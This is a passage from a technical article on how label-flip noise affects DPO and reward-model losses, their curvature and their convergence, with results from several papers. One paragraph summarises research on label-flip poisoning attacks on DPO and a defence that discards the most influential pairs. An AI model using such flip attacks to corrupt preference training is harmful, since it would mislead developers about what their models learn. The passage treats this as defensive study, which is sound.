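The constant c is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. The correction is again linear, so it doesn't change the curvature, but this one slopes downwards.

To see why the loss is unbiased, let z be the margin in favour of the response that the labeller really preferred. With probability 1 − ε the label is recorded correctly and the loss is −log σ(z) − cz. With probability ε it is reversed and the loss is −log σ(−z) + cz, which equals −log σ(z) + z + cz. The average is

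−log σ(z) + [ε − (1 − 2ε)c]z = −log σ(z),

the clean loss at every z. The same construction works for any loss on a pair, including the squared and hinge losses, and for a separate reward model as well as for DPO.

The slope of the robust loss is −σ(−z) − c. This agrees with a lemma in the paper, in which the weight on each pair's gradient is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO and minus ε for conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that robust DPO moves faster in the right direction on average, although a flipped label also pushes it harder in the wrong one. For the example pair at z = 0 with 10% flips, the expected slope is −0.381 with the robust loss, −0.305 with the standard loss and −0.244 with the conservative loss.

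The correction makes the gradients noisier. Each recorded label acts like a target of 1.125 or −0.125 instead of 1 or 0, so the variance of the slope is q(1 − q)/(1 − 2ε)². That is 0.246 for the example pair, compared with 0.157 for the standard loss on the same labels and 0.105 with clean labels. The value of the loss also becomes noisier. Before the division by 1 − 2ε, flips give it a variance of ε(1 − ε)z², which grows with the square of the margin. The paper bounds this variance by assuming bounded rewards.

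### A model that can fit every pair

The robust loss is unbiased, meaning that it matches the clean-label loss on average over many labels. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit each label separately, the loss has no lower bound. Its slope never rises above −c, so the margin keeps growing at a steady rate, even on pairs with flipped labels.

In gradient descent on a single pair, starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1 and ε = 0.1, the standard loss brings z to only about 6.9 after 1,000 steps, because its slope shrinks as z grows. The conservative loss stops at 2.2, while the robust loss reaches about 127.

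Repeated labels don't always solve the problem. If a share s of a pair's recorded labels favours the first response, the robust loss is lowest where σ(z) = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which has no solution once s reaches 1 − ε. For example, if 20 people label a pair whose true winner is certain, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 68% chance that at least 18 labels favour the winner. The loss then has no finite minimum, even though ε is exactly right.

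Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by restricting the parameters to a bounded set, where the loss always has a minimum. In practice, avoiding it requires a short training run or a limit on the size of the rewards. Sharing parameters across many similar pairs also helps, because opposing labels then push the same margin in opposite directions.

### The exact noisy likelihood

Under uniform flips, a model that gives the first response a clean preference probability of σ(z) predicts the recorded label with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z). Maximum likelihood therefore leads to the loss

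−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

It falls from −log ε for a model that is certain the label is wrong to −log(1 − ε) for one that is certain it is right. At ε = 0.1 these limits are 2.30 and 0.11. A function that is bounded in both directions and isn't constant can't be convex. With m = log((1 − ε)/ε), its slope and curvature are

σ(z) − σ(z + m) and σ(z)σ(−z) − σ(z + m)σ(−z − m).

The curvature is negative whenever z is below −m/2, which is −1.10 at ε = 0.1. The slope is steepest at that point, where it equals −0.5, and approaches zero on both sides. Since the curvature never exceeds ¼, a step size that is safe for the standard loss is also safe for this one.

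The table compares the losses on one recorded label at ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Slope at z = −6 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 6 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.998 | −0.500 | −0.002 | 0, as z grows |
| Conservative | −0.898 | −0.400 | 0.098 | 0.325, at z = 2.20 |
| Robust | −1.123 | −0.625 | −0.127 | none |
| Exact likelihood | −0.019 | −0.400 | −0.002 | 0.105, as z grows |

A label that contradicts a confident model has almost no influence under the exact likelihood. At z = −6, the loss's slope is about 2% of the standard loss's slope. This limits the damage from flips once the model has learned the right order from other pairs, but a confidently wrong model also gets little correction, as with the reverse KL and the sigmoid loss. The exact likelihood approaches a scaled copy of the sigmoid loss as ε approaches one half. At the start of training, the loss does not reduce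 the influence of flipped labels, because every label has the same slope at z = 0.

### Correcting the margin restores the flat minimum

The robust loss and the exact-likelihood loss, averaged over flipped labels, both have their minimum at the true log-odds, Δ/T*. The table shows the resulting curvature for two pairs with T = T* = 1 and 10% flips.

| Loss | Minimum, gap 2 | Curvature there | Minimum, gap 8 | Curvature there |
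|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.42 | 0.157 | 2.19 | 0.090 |
| Conservative | 1.07 | 0.191 | 1.51 | 0.148 |
| Robust | 2 | 0.105 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Exact likelihood | 2 | 0.045 | 8 | 0.0000008 |

Label flips improve conditioning by moving the minimum inward, so a loss that moves it back out loses that improvement. The expected robust loss equals the clean loss, so its condition number for a gap of 8 is again 746. For the exact likelihood, the ratio of the largest curvature to the curvature at the minimum is more than 200,000. Conservative DPO is better conditioned than the standard loss because it distorts the margin even more.

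The robust loss and the exact likelihood loss give the same estimate of a single pair's gap, so the robust loss's higher curvature doesn't make its estimate more precise. For any share s of recorded labels, both losses are lowest where σ(z) = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), provided this equation has a solution. They differ in how training reaches that minimum and, when pairs share parameters, in how they weigh one pair against another.

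### FA-DPO and its convergence theorem

FA-DPO, the method in which Xu and colleagues predict a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as length, uses the exact likelihood with that pair's ε. Its gradient weight is the DPO weight σ(−z) multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(z)/(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

When ε is below one half, flipping labels at rate ε is equivalent to guessing at random on a fraction 2ε of the pairs, and this factor is the model's probability that the recorded label came from a real judgement rather than a guess. Xu and colleagues point out that the factor rises with the model's confidence in the label. The whole weight peaks at z = −m/2, because σ(−z) falls as the factor rises. At ε = ½ the weight is zero. Above one half it is negative, so the method trains on the reversed label.

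If the flip rates are correct, the loss has the same minimiser as the standard loss on clean data. The rates have to be learned, so training starts with a warm-up period for the flip model, then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77–85% without the warm-up and 97–99% with it.

The paper also proves a geometric rate of convergence for the flip model's parameters ω. With step size η, gradient descent satisfies

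‖ω_new − ω*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖ω_old − ω*‖²

for some μ > 0, where ω* is the optimum. The theorem assumes that the language model already predicts the clean preference probabilities exactly, that the features and parameters are bounded, and that the features vary in every direction. The proof also needs p to stay a fixed distance away from one half, because an evenly split pair contains no information about ε.

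Under these conditions, the result holds only near the optimum and doesn't cover the language model's parameters, so it is much narrower than a guarantee for FA-DPO as a whole. The observed probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p can also be written as p + (1 − 2p)ε, so the loss has the same bounded, non-convex shape in the flip model's score as it has in z. Xu and colleagues establish positive curvature only close to ω*. They allow any step size below 2/L, but the stated rate is safe only up to 1/L and can fail near 2/L, even on a quadratic. With curvatures of 20 and 1 and η = 0.0995, the squared error in the steep direction shrinks by 2% per step, whereas the formula gives 10%.

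### Reweighting the pairs

Other methods change how much each label counts. If labels for the first response have weight g₁ and labels for the second have weight g₂, the minimum of the weighted logistic loss is at

z = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₁/g₂),

as Qu and colleagues show in their paper on reweighted DPO. For the example pair with 10% flips, a ratio of 1.79 would bring the minimum back to 2. With fixed weights, the curvature is σ(z)σ(−z) times the average weight, so this correction also returns the minimum to a flatter place.

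Choosing that ratio requires knowing both p and q, so practical methods use signals from training. ROPO alternates between reducing the gradients of pairs with uncertain labels and filtering out suspected flips. Dr. DPO makes training less sensitive to pairs with a high loss, using ideas from distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against differences between the training data and the data that matter. Qu and colleagues propose PACMR-DPO, which trains a small network to set the weights. The network's objective rewards predictions that stay the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

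The simplest weight is the model's probability σ(z) for the recorded label. If training treats this weight as a constant, the slope of the logistic loss becomes −σ(z)σ(−z), which is the slope of the sigmoid loss. Giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability can therefore turn the logistic loss into a symmetric loss that tolerates uniform flips without an estimate of ε.

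PACMR-DPO learned lower weights, on average, for flipped labels than for correct ones. With 20% of labels flipped in a summarisation dataset, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. The difference shrank as noise increased. With 40% of labels flipped in a dialogue dataset, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

### Tests with uniform flips

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO by training gpt2-large, a small and now old language model, to write positive film reviews. They gave it the first 20 tokens of reviews from IMDb and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and reversed 40% of the labels. The table shows the average reward after training, either with DPO for 1,000 steps or with a separate reward model and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

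| Training | Clean labels | Standard loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The DPO results fit the single-pair analysis. The classifier always picks the response with the higher reward, so p is 1 and q is 0.6 for every pair. The standard loss has its minimum at z = 0.41 and the conservative loss at 0.08, very close to the reference model's value of zero. Robust DPO has no finite minimum, so it keeps pushing the model towards positive reviews, which does no harm when the reward can't rise much above 0.99. The gap between the standard and conservative losses is less certain, since the standard run's reward had dropped to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering. The analysis also doesn't predict that smoothing would help with PPO, where smoothing may have kept the reward model from memorising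 flipped labels.

A second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown, and added no further flips. The researchers tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 in robust DPO, and 0.1 gave the best results. With Llama-2-7b, robust DPO then raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for standard DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

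*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares more methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe responses. Its own method combines two of the ideas above. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the loss for the opposite label on the few pairs in each batch whose labels conflict most with the model's predictions. Mixing with weight w gives −log σ(z) + wz, so this is conservative DPO with a smoothing rate that depends on the pair. The method also pulls the highest losses in a batch towards a threshold, which reduces their gradients without removing them.

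The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the trained model's response safer than the dataset's preferred response. The model was Pythia-2.8B, which scored 40.2% before training.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
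| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Conservative and robust DPO are hard to tell apart from standard DPO here. With about 3,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, and seven of the eight differences from standard DPO are smaller than 1.3 points. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO are clearly ahead, but they already led by 13 and 16 points with no labels flipped. Between 0% and 30% flips, CompassDPO lost 4.8 points and standard DPO lost 2.4, partly because standard DPO's score had little room to fall. The comparison is more favourable to CompassDPO on the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response, which rose from 13% to 22% for CompassDPO, from 17% to 32% for Dr. DPO and from 57% to 69% for standard DPO.

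On Llama-3-8B with no added flips, robust DPO reached a win rate of 82%, standard DPO 69% and conservative DPO 59%. Robust DPO's advantage here could reflect mistakes already in the dataset. It could also reflect stronger training, because the slopes of the three losses rank in the same order and Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all of them. They gave the baselines the settings recommended in the original papers. If that meant one value of ε throughout, it could match at most one of the four flip rates.

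Qu and colleagues compared several methods directly with standard DPO, using Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table shows how often each method's response won on 800 prompts. The remaining comparisons include ties.

| Method | Summaries: 20%, 30%, 40% flips | Dialogue: 20%, 30%, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 14%, 11%, 11% | 19%, 14%, 13% |
| Robust DPO | 45%, 54%, 52% | 45%, 50%, 41% |
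| Dr. DPO | 55%, 61%, 50% | 61%, 61%, 40% |
| Fixed weight σ(z) | 55%, 62%, 49% | 63%, 64%, 38% |
| PACMR-DPO | 62%, 61%, 61% | 65%, 74%, 41% |

Conservative DPO lost to standard DPO more often than it won in all six settings, while the other four methods won more often than they lost. This is stronger evidence than the CompassDPO comparison against using smoothing to correct for flipped labels. Dr. DPO's results are within about three points of those for the fixed weight σ(z) in every setting, so much of its benefit could come from giving less weight to labels that the model considers improbable.

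### When the flip rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the developer uses e. The robust loss and the exact likelihood then fit σ(z) = t, where

t − ½ = [(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)](p − ½).

If e is too low, some of the distortion remains. With a true rate of 10% and an assumed rate of 5%, the result is the same as with no correction and a true rate of 5.6%. If e is too high, t moves too far from one half and can pass 1, where the loss has no finite minimum. The table shows the fitted z for the example pair, whose true z is 2, when 10% of labels are flipped.

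| Assumed flip rate | Conservative loss | Robust loss and exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| 15% | 0.91 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 0.77 | no finite minimum |

Overestimating the rate by ten percentage points is therefore worse than ignoring the flips. With that error, the loss on every pair with a gap above 1.95 no longer has a finite minimum. The robust loss then pushes the margins outwards at a steady rate, while the exact likelihood does so more and more slowly. Conservative DPO always has a finite minimum, but raising its ε only moves the margin further from its true value.

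Developers can easily overestimate e, because ordinary disagreement looks like error. If a developer mistook the 12% of minority labels on the clean example pair for flips and set e to 12%, t would be 1, and the model would learn that the winner is certain.

Setting ε to the correct average flip rate can still be wrong for most pairs. In the earlier dataset, half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and 20% flips, and the other half have a gap of 8 and no flips, so the average flip rate is 10%. Robust DPO with ε = 0.1 raises the fitted margin on the close pairs from 0.30 to 0.37, which is nearer the true gap of 0.5. On the obvious pairs, t is 1.12, and because this is above 1, their margins grow without limit.

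Xu and colleagues tested a more extreme case. They scored each pair with a logistic model of its features and reversed the label whenever the score passed a threshold, so the features alone determined which labels were flipped. The table shows how often Pythia-1B's implicit reward correctly ordered clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Flips | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
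|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 55.2% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO beat standard DPO at flip rates up to 30%, but at 40% it did worse than both standard DPO and chance. When a pair's label is always flipped, robust DPO's extra slope pushes in the wrong direction every time, and no single ε can prevent that. FA-DPO can assign such a pair a flip rate above one half and reverse the label. The test favours FA-DPO because the flips came from the same kind of logistic model that it fits, although it used only features based on length. At 10% flips, robust DPO ordered pairs four points more accurately than standard DPO, but its responses beat the starting model's 57% of the time, compared with 60% for standard DPO.

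## From one pair to the parameters of a reward model

Training changes a model's parameters, and one parameter usually affects the margins of many pairs. The curvature of a single pair, σ′(z) = σ(z)σ(−z), is therefore only one factor in the Hessian, which limits the step size. The choice of responses to compare and the features that describe them can affect the Hessian more than label noise does. In a neural network, the Hessian also depends directly on the labels.

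### One free reward per response

The simplest reward model has one adjustable number for each response to a prompt. With T = 1, the margin between responses i and j is rᵢ − rⱼ, and the curvature of the pair's loss is cᵢⱼ = σ′(rᵢ − rⱼ). If we move the rewards in a direction u, the curvature of the total loss in that direction is

Σ nᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ)²,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. The matrix behind this formula is a weighted graph Laplacian. The graph has a point for each response and an edge between any two responses that the dataset compares, with weight nᵢⱼcᵢⱼ. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the total weight of the edges that meet at one response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of one edge. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, derive this matrix for the Bradley–Terry model and point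 out that it doesn't depend on who won. At any given rewards, flips therefore leave the whole Hessian unchanged, as they do for one pair. They can change it only by moving the minimum.

If every uᵢ is the same, the sum is zero, so the loss is exactly flat in the direction that adds a constant to all the rewards. Comparisons don't determine this constant, which is harmless. If the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, this is the only flat direction. If the responses split into groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own free constant, and comparisons within the groups cannot rank a response in one group against a response in another, however many there are.

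The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is the curvature in the flattest of the remaining directions, and it depends heavily on the graph. Suppose all pairs have the same curvature and the dataset compares ten responses in a chain, each only with its neighbours. The eigenvalue is then about 20 times smaller than if the same number of comparisons covered all pairs evenly. For a chain of 100 responses, it is about 2,000 times smaller. In the flattest direction, the rewards rise gradually from one end of the chain to the other, so each comparison covers only a small part of the change. Label noise has a much smaller effect: if neighbours on a chain have reward gaps of 2, flipping 10% of the labels raises every edge weight at the minimum, and so the smallest eigenvalue, by only half.

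Fotakis and colleagues cite a result for comparisons with bounded gaps, in which the number of comparisons needed to estimate n rewards to a given accuracy grows as n/λ. Here λ is the same second-smallest eigenvalue, but of the graph's Laplacian before weighting by curvature.

### Three responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 4

The earlier example of three responses is small enough to work out in full. Let a be the curvature of each neighbouring pair and b that of the outer pair. With one comparison per pair, the rows of the Hessian are (a + b, −a, −b), (−a, 2a, −a) and (−b, −a, a + b). Its eigenvalues are

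- 0, for adding a constant to all three rewards
- a + 2b, for moving the top and bottom rewards apart while the middle one stays put
- 3a, for moving the middle reward against the other two.

At the minimum for clean labels, the curvatures are a = σ′(2) = 0.105 and b = σ′(4) = 0.018, so the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.140. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the fitted gap between top and bottom from 4 to 2.43, which raises a to 0.176, b to 0.074 and the eigenvalue to 0.325. The table also includes a dataset without the outer pair.

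| | All pairs, no flips | All pairs, 10% flips | Neighbours only, no flips | Neighbours only, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted gap, top to bottom | 4 | 2.43 | 4 | 2.83 |
| Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | 0.140 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.157 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.315 | 0.529 | 0.315 | 0.472 |
| Smallest non-zero eigenvalue per comparison | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.052 | 0.079 |

Label noise also changes which dataset has the better-curved minimum. With clean labels, comparing the two extreme items is slightly wasteful, because the result is nearly certain and the pair adds almost no curvature. When some labels are flipped, the extreme pair adds four times as much curvature as with clean labels, and including it raises the smallest eigenvalue per comparison by more than a third. But the fitted gap is also further from the true one.

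The loss on a finite dataset may have no minimum. A response that wins every comparison gets an infinite reward, and the same can happen to a group of responses. A minimum exists exactly when, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one from the other. Bong and Rinaldo restate this condition, which goes back to Zermelo and Ford, and prove that it rarely fails when there is enough curvature. With d responses, it fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the summed Hessian, taken at the true rewards, is at least 2 log d.

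Flips make such failures rarer by adding comparisons in which the weaker response is labelled the winner. If labellers compare each of the three pairs ten times, the top response has a 23% chance of winning all 20 of its comparisons when the labels are clean, and a 3% chance when the flip rate is 10%.

### Flips break the Bradley–Terry model

In the example with 10% flips, no set of rewards reproduces the observed log-odds of all three pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the general rule that rewards can reproduce the observed log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the sum going up through the two neighbouring pairs and back down through the outer one is 1.42 + 1.42 − 2.05 = 0.78 (computed from unrounded values).

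Xing models inattention rather than label flips. The log-odds of a preference are the true reward gap times an attention multiplier, which may differ between pairs because some differences are harder to notice. A multiplier shared by all pairs only rescales the rewards, as a higher labeller temperature does. Uniform flips act like a multiplier that shrinks as the gap grows. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.71 for a gap of 2, 0.51 for a gap of 4 and 0.27 for a gap of 8.

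When no rewards fit the log-odds exactly, Xing shows that logistic training approximates them, for small log-odds, by a least-squares fit that weights each pair by how often it occurs. This fit discards the cyclic part of the log-odds, and it can rank responses wrongly even if the majority prefers the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. For a small number s, the log-odds are s for A over B, s for A over C and 5s for B over C. With equal numbers of comparisons and C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 2.67s for A and 3.33s for B, so B is wrongly ranked first.

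Uniform flips can also reverse a ranking. For example, suppose four responses have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 8, and the dataset compares 0 with 2, 2 with 4, and 0 with 8. With 10% flips and unlimited data, the fitted rewards are 0, 1.42, 2.83 and 2.19. The best response ends up below the second best because the flips shrink the gap of 8 far more than the two gaps of 2 combined. The graph of comparisons has no loops, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the observed probabilities perfectly and the error can't be detected from the loss.

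The reversal can happen only if responses face different mixes of opponents. If the developer draws both responses of each pair independently from the same distribution, all responses face the same mix. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate. A better response still has a higher average win rate under uniform flips, so it gets a higher reward.

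Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a similar result for IPO, the squared loss on margins. IPO preserves the order under any such sampling distribution as long as the chance of winning never falls when a response is replaced by a higher-ranked one or its opponent by a lower-ranked one. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property with or without uniform flips, but flip rates that vary from pair to pair can destroy it. Chen and colleagues also show that for some preferences that have a consistent order but lack this property, the sampling distribution alone can put the best response in any position except last.

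A poor fit is hard to see in the training loss. In the example with three responses, the misfit adds 0.0044 to an average loss of 0.448, or about 1%. Xing looked for this misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06). The votes are therefore fairly good evidence that one score per model does not fit exactly, but the cause is unclear, because uneven attention, uniform flips and the pooling of many prompts and voters could all create loops.

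### Linear reward models

Since most responses in reward modelling appear in only one comparison, free rewards would leave a graph of isolated pairs, each with a flat direction of its own. Shared parameters solve this problem. A linear reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of the response's features. If v is the difference between the features of the two responses and θ holds the weights, then z = θ·v/T and the Hessian is the average over pairs of

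σ′(z) v vᵀ / T².

Without the factor σ′(z)/T², this would be the average of v vᵀ, which is the uncentred covariance matrix of the feature differences. The model with free rewards is the special case in which every response has its own feature.

Because σ′ never exceeds ¼, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 1/(4T²) times the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If a feature never differs within a pair, as with prompt length, the loss has no curvature along that feature's weight at any flip rate. Closely related features leave a direction with very little curvature. For example, if the only features are a response's length and its number of paragraphs, and their differences have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the covariance matrix has a condition number of 199. If all pairs have similar margins, the Hessian has the same condition number, and flips that raise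 every pair's curvature by the same factor don't change it.

Label noise helps when the curvature itself is uneven. Suppose two features vary equally, and half the pairs differ only in the first, with a gap of 8, while the other half differ only in the second, with a gap of 1. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers the condition number at the minimum from 586 to 2.4. The large improvement for single pairs can therefore carry over to a linear model, but only when obvious pairs provide most of the information about some direction.

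Label flips also do more damage when the loss has flat directions. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO with a log-linear policy, where reversing a label adds a fixed vector, βv, to the pair's gradient, whatever the current parameters. The size of this effect is therefore known before training, and their defence removes the K pairs for which it is largest. They prove that the parameters then stay within a fixed distance of those learned from clean labels. This distance is a bound on the gradient error divided by the lower bound μ on the curvature, so the same flips can move the parameters further when μ is smaller.

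### What the published smoothness bounds assume

A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so their normalising constants are equal and cancel, which makes z linear in the parameters again. Yang and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most 1, so the difference between two of them has length at most 2. The curvature of the DPO loss in the parameters is therefore at most β² · ¼ · 2² = β², whether or not the label is flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues also work with log-linear policies. Yang and colleagues leave guarantees for other models to future work.

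Their lower bound μ is the product of β², the smallest σ′(z) that occurs during training, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences. It is positive only because they assume that training stays in a bounded region and that the features vary in every direction in which training moves. Theorists who study the tabular case, in which each response has its own free reward, often make a similar assumption. Bong and Rinaldo note that earlier work got strong convexity by capping the rewards at a known value, and they avoid the cap by measuring distance with a different function. In the tabular case, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of the unweighted Laplacian, which gives an upper bound of ¾ for the three responses.

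Rho proves that the second derivative of a weighted DPO loss with respect to the log-ratio difference h is at most w_max β²/4, where w_max is the largest weight on any pair, and concludes that the method keeps DPO's "benign optimization geometry". The bound holds for any network, but it doesn't account for the curvature of h in the network's parameters, so it doesn't give a safe step size for updating them.

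### Where the label enters a neural network's Hessian

In a neural reward model the scaled margin z is a nonlinear function of the parameters. Let t be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. Differentiating the logistic loss twice with the chain rule gives

σ′(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + (σ(z) − t) ∇²z,

where ∇z is the vector of first derivatives of z in the parameters and ∇²z is the matrix of second derivatives. Qu and colleagues, in the LSC-DPO paper, give the same formula for a correctly ordered pair, with −σ(−z) in place of σ(z) − t. The first term contains no label and never has negative eigenvalues. The second term contains the label, and ∇²z can have eigenvalues of either sign.

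Flipping a label therefore adds ∇²z to that pair's Hessian. On average over uniform flips, the change is ε(2p − 1)∇²z, which is the second derivative of the tilt ε(2p − 1)z that flips add to the expected loss. This tilt is linear in z, but it can change the curvature because z is no longer linear in the parameters.

A network with two weights, z = ab, shows how much a reversed label can change the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. At a = b = 1, a label in favour of the first response gives curvatures of 0.27 and 0.12 along the two principal directions. Reversing the label changes them to −0.73 and 1.12. The largest curvature is about four times as high and the loss is no longer locally convex, although the loss as a function of z has the same curvature under both labels.

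The expected loss has a saddle point at a = b = 0, where the curvatures are q − ½ and −(q − ½). For the example pair with a gap of 2, a label-flip rate of 10% changes the negative curvature from −0.381 to −0.305, so the descent from the saddle is less steep.

At the minimum σ(z) equals q, so the expected label term vanishes and only the first term remains. Flips increase this term by moving z towards zero, which raises σ′(z), but they also decrease it, because a smaller z requires smaller weights, which make z less sensitive to each weight. When a = b, the curvature across the minimum is 2q(1 − q)z.

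| Gap | Curvature in z, no flips | Curvature in z, 10% flips | Curvature in the weights, no flips | Curvature in the weights, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.216 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.157 | 0.420 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.396 |

For the large gap, label flips still turn a nearly flat minimum into a well-curved one. For a gap of 2, the gain in curvature shrinks from 50% to 6%, and for a gap of 1, flips make the minimum flatter. A second direction has no curvature, because raising a and lowering b can leave their product unchanged. Real networks have many such directions, and noise doesn't remove them.

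The sensitivity of the margins can also change during training, which may be why the gradient norm tripled in the DPO run that Qu and colleagues tracked. If ∇z had tripled on every pair, the first term of the Hessian would have grown about ninefold. The norm could instead have grown because the gradients of different pairs began to point in more similar directions.

### Measured eigenvalues

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained language models with three preference losses, DPO, SimPO and their own GAPO, and measured the models' Hessians. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead of DPO's comparison with a reference model, and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. GAPO moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall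 most.

The full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to compute, so Cho and colleagues restricted it to the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They estimated its eigenvalues with the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the extreme eigenvalues of a matrix from its products with vectors, without storing the matrix. The figures are averages over 1,000 training samples.

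| Loss | Largest eigenvalue | Average of the five largest | Most negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | 94.9 | −81.4 |

The first term of the Hessian, σ′(z)∇z∇zᵀ, has no negative eigenvalues, so the negative ones must come from the term that contains the label. For DPO, the most negative eigenvalue is 96% as large in magnitude as the most positive one. A theory that keeps only the first term would not account for this negative curvature.

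A language model's final layer does not behave like a log-linear model, even though its scores are linear in its weights. The model normalises its probabilities separately at every token, and the normalising constant depends on the text so far. After the first token, that text differs between the two responses, so the constants don't cancel. With a correct label, the preferred response's constants add positive curvature to the loss and the rejected response's constants add negative curvature. Flipping the label reverses both signs.

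Cho and colleagues compared losses rather than flip rates, so these measurements don't show how noise affects the eigenvalues. The average of the per-sample extreme eigenvalues can also be much larger than the extremes of the Hessian for the whole dataset, where positive and negative curvature from different pairs may cancel. Cho and colleagues call the analysis a targeted probe, not an estimate for the full model. When they limited GAPO's perturbation to the final layer, its win rate with Llama-3-8B fell from 23.7% to 20.7%, which suggests the other layers matter too.

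A separate experiment connects flipped labels with the network's sensitivity. Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs through the first epoch of GAPO training. The perturbation came to lower the margins of flipped pairs more than those of correct pairs, and by the end of the epoch flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average. Flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. To a first approximation, the drop in a pair's margin is the length of the margin's gradient times how closely that gradient aligns with the batch average. Label noise can therefore be associated with differences in ∇z between pairs as well as with the residual σ(z) − t, though most of the pairs with the lowest weights had correct labels.

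## How fast training converges

If a model can fit every recorded label at once, the logistic loss has no finite minimum, and gradient descent with a small fixed step size removes a smaller fraction of the remaining loss at each step. If the labels conflict, the loss has a finite minimum with positive curvature, and near that minimum each step shrinks the error by a constant factor. Unless the model can fit flipped labels individually, they create such conflicts and so change the kind of convergence as well as its speed.

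### Labels that all agree

If every label on a pair favours the first response and T = 1, each gradient descent step raises z by ησ(−z), which is close to ηe^(−z) once z is large. This makes e^z grow by about η per step, so z is close to log(ηt) after t steps. With the safe step size of 4, z reaches 6.0 after 100 steps, 8.3 after 1,000 and 10.6 after 10,000. The loss falls to 0.0025, 0.00025 and 0.000025 respectively, so reducing it by another factor of ten takes ten times as many steps.

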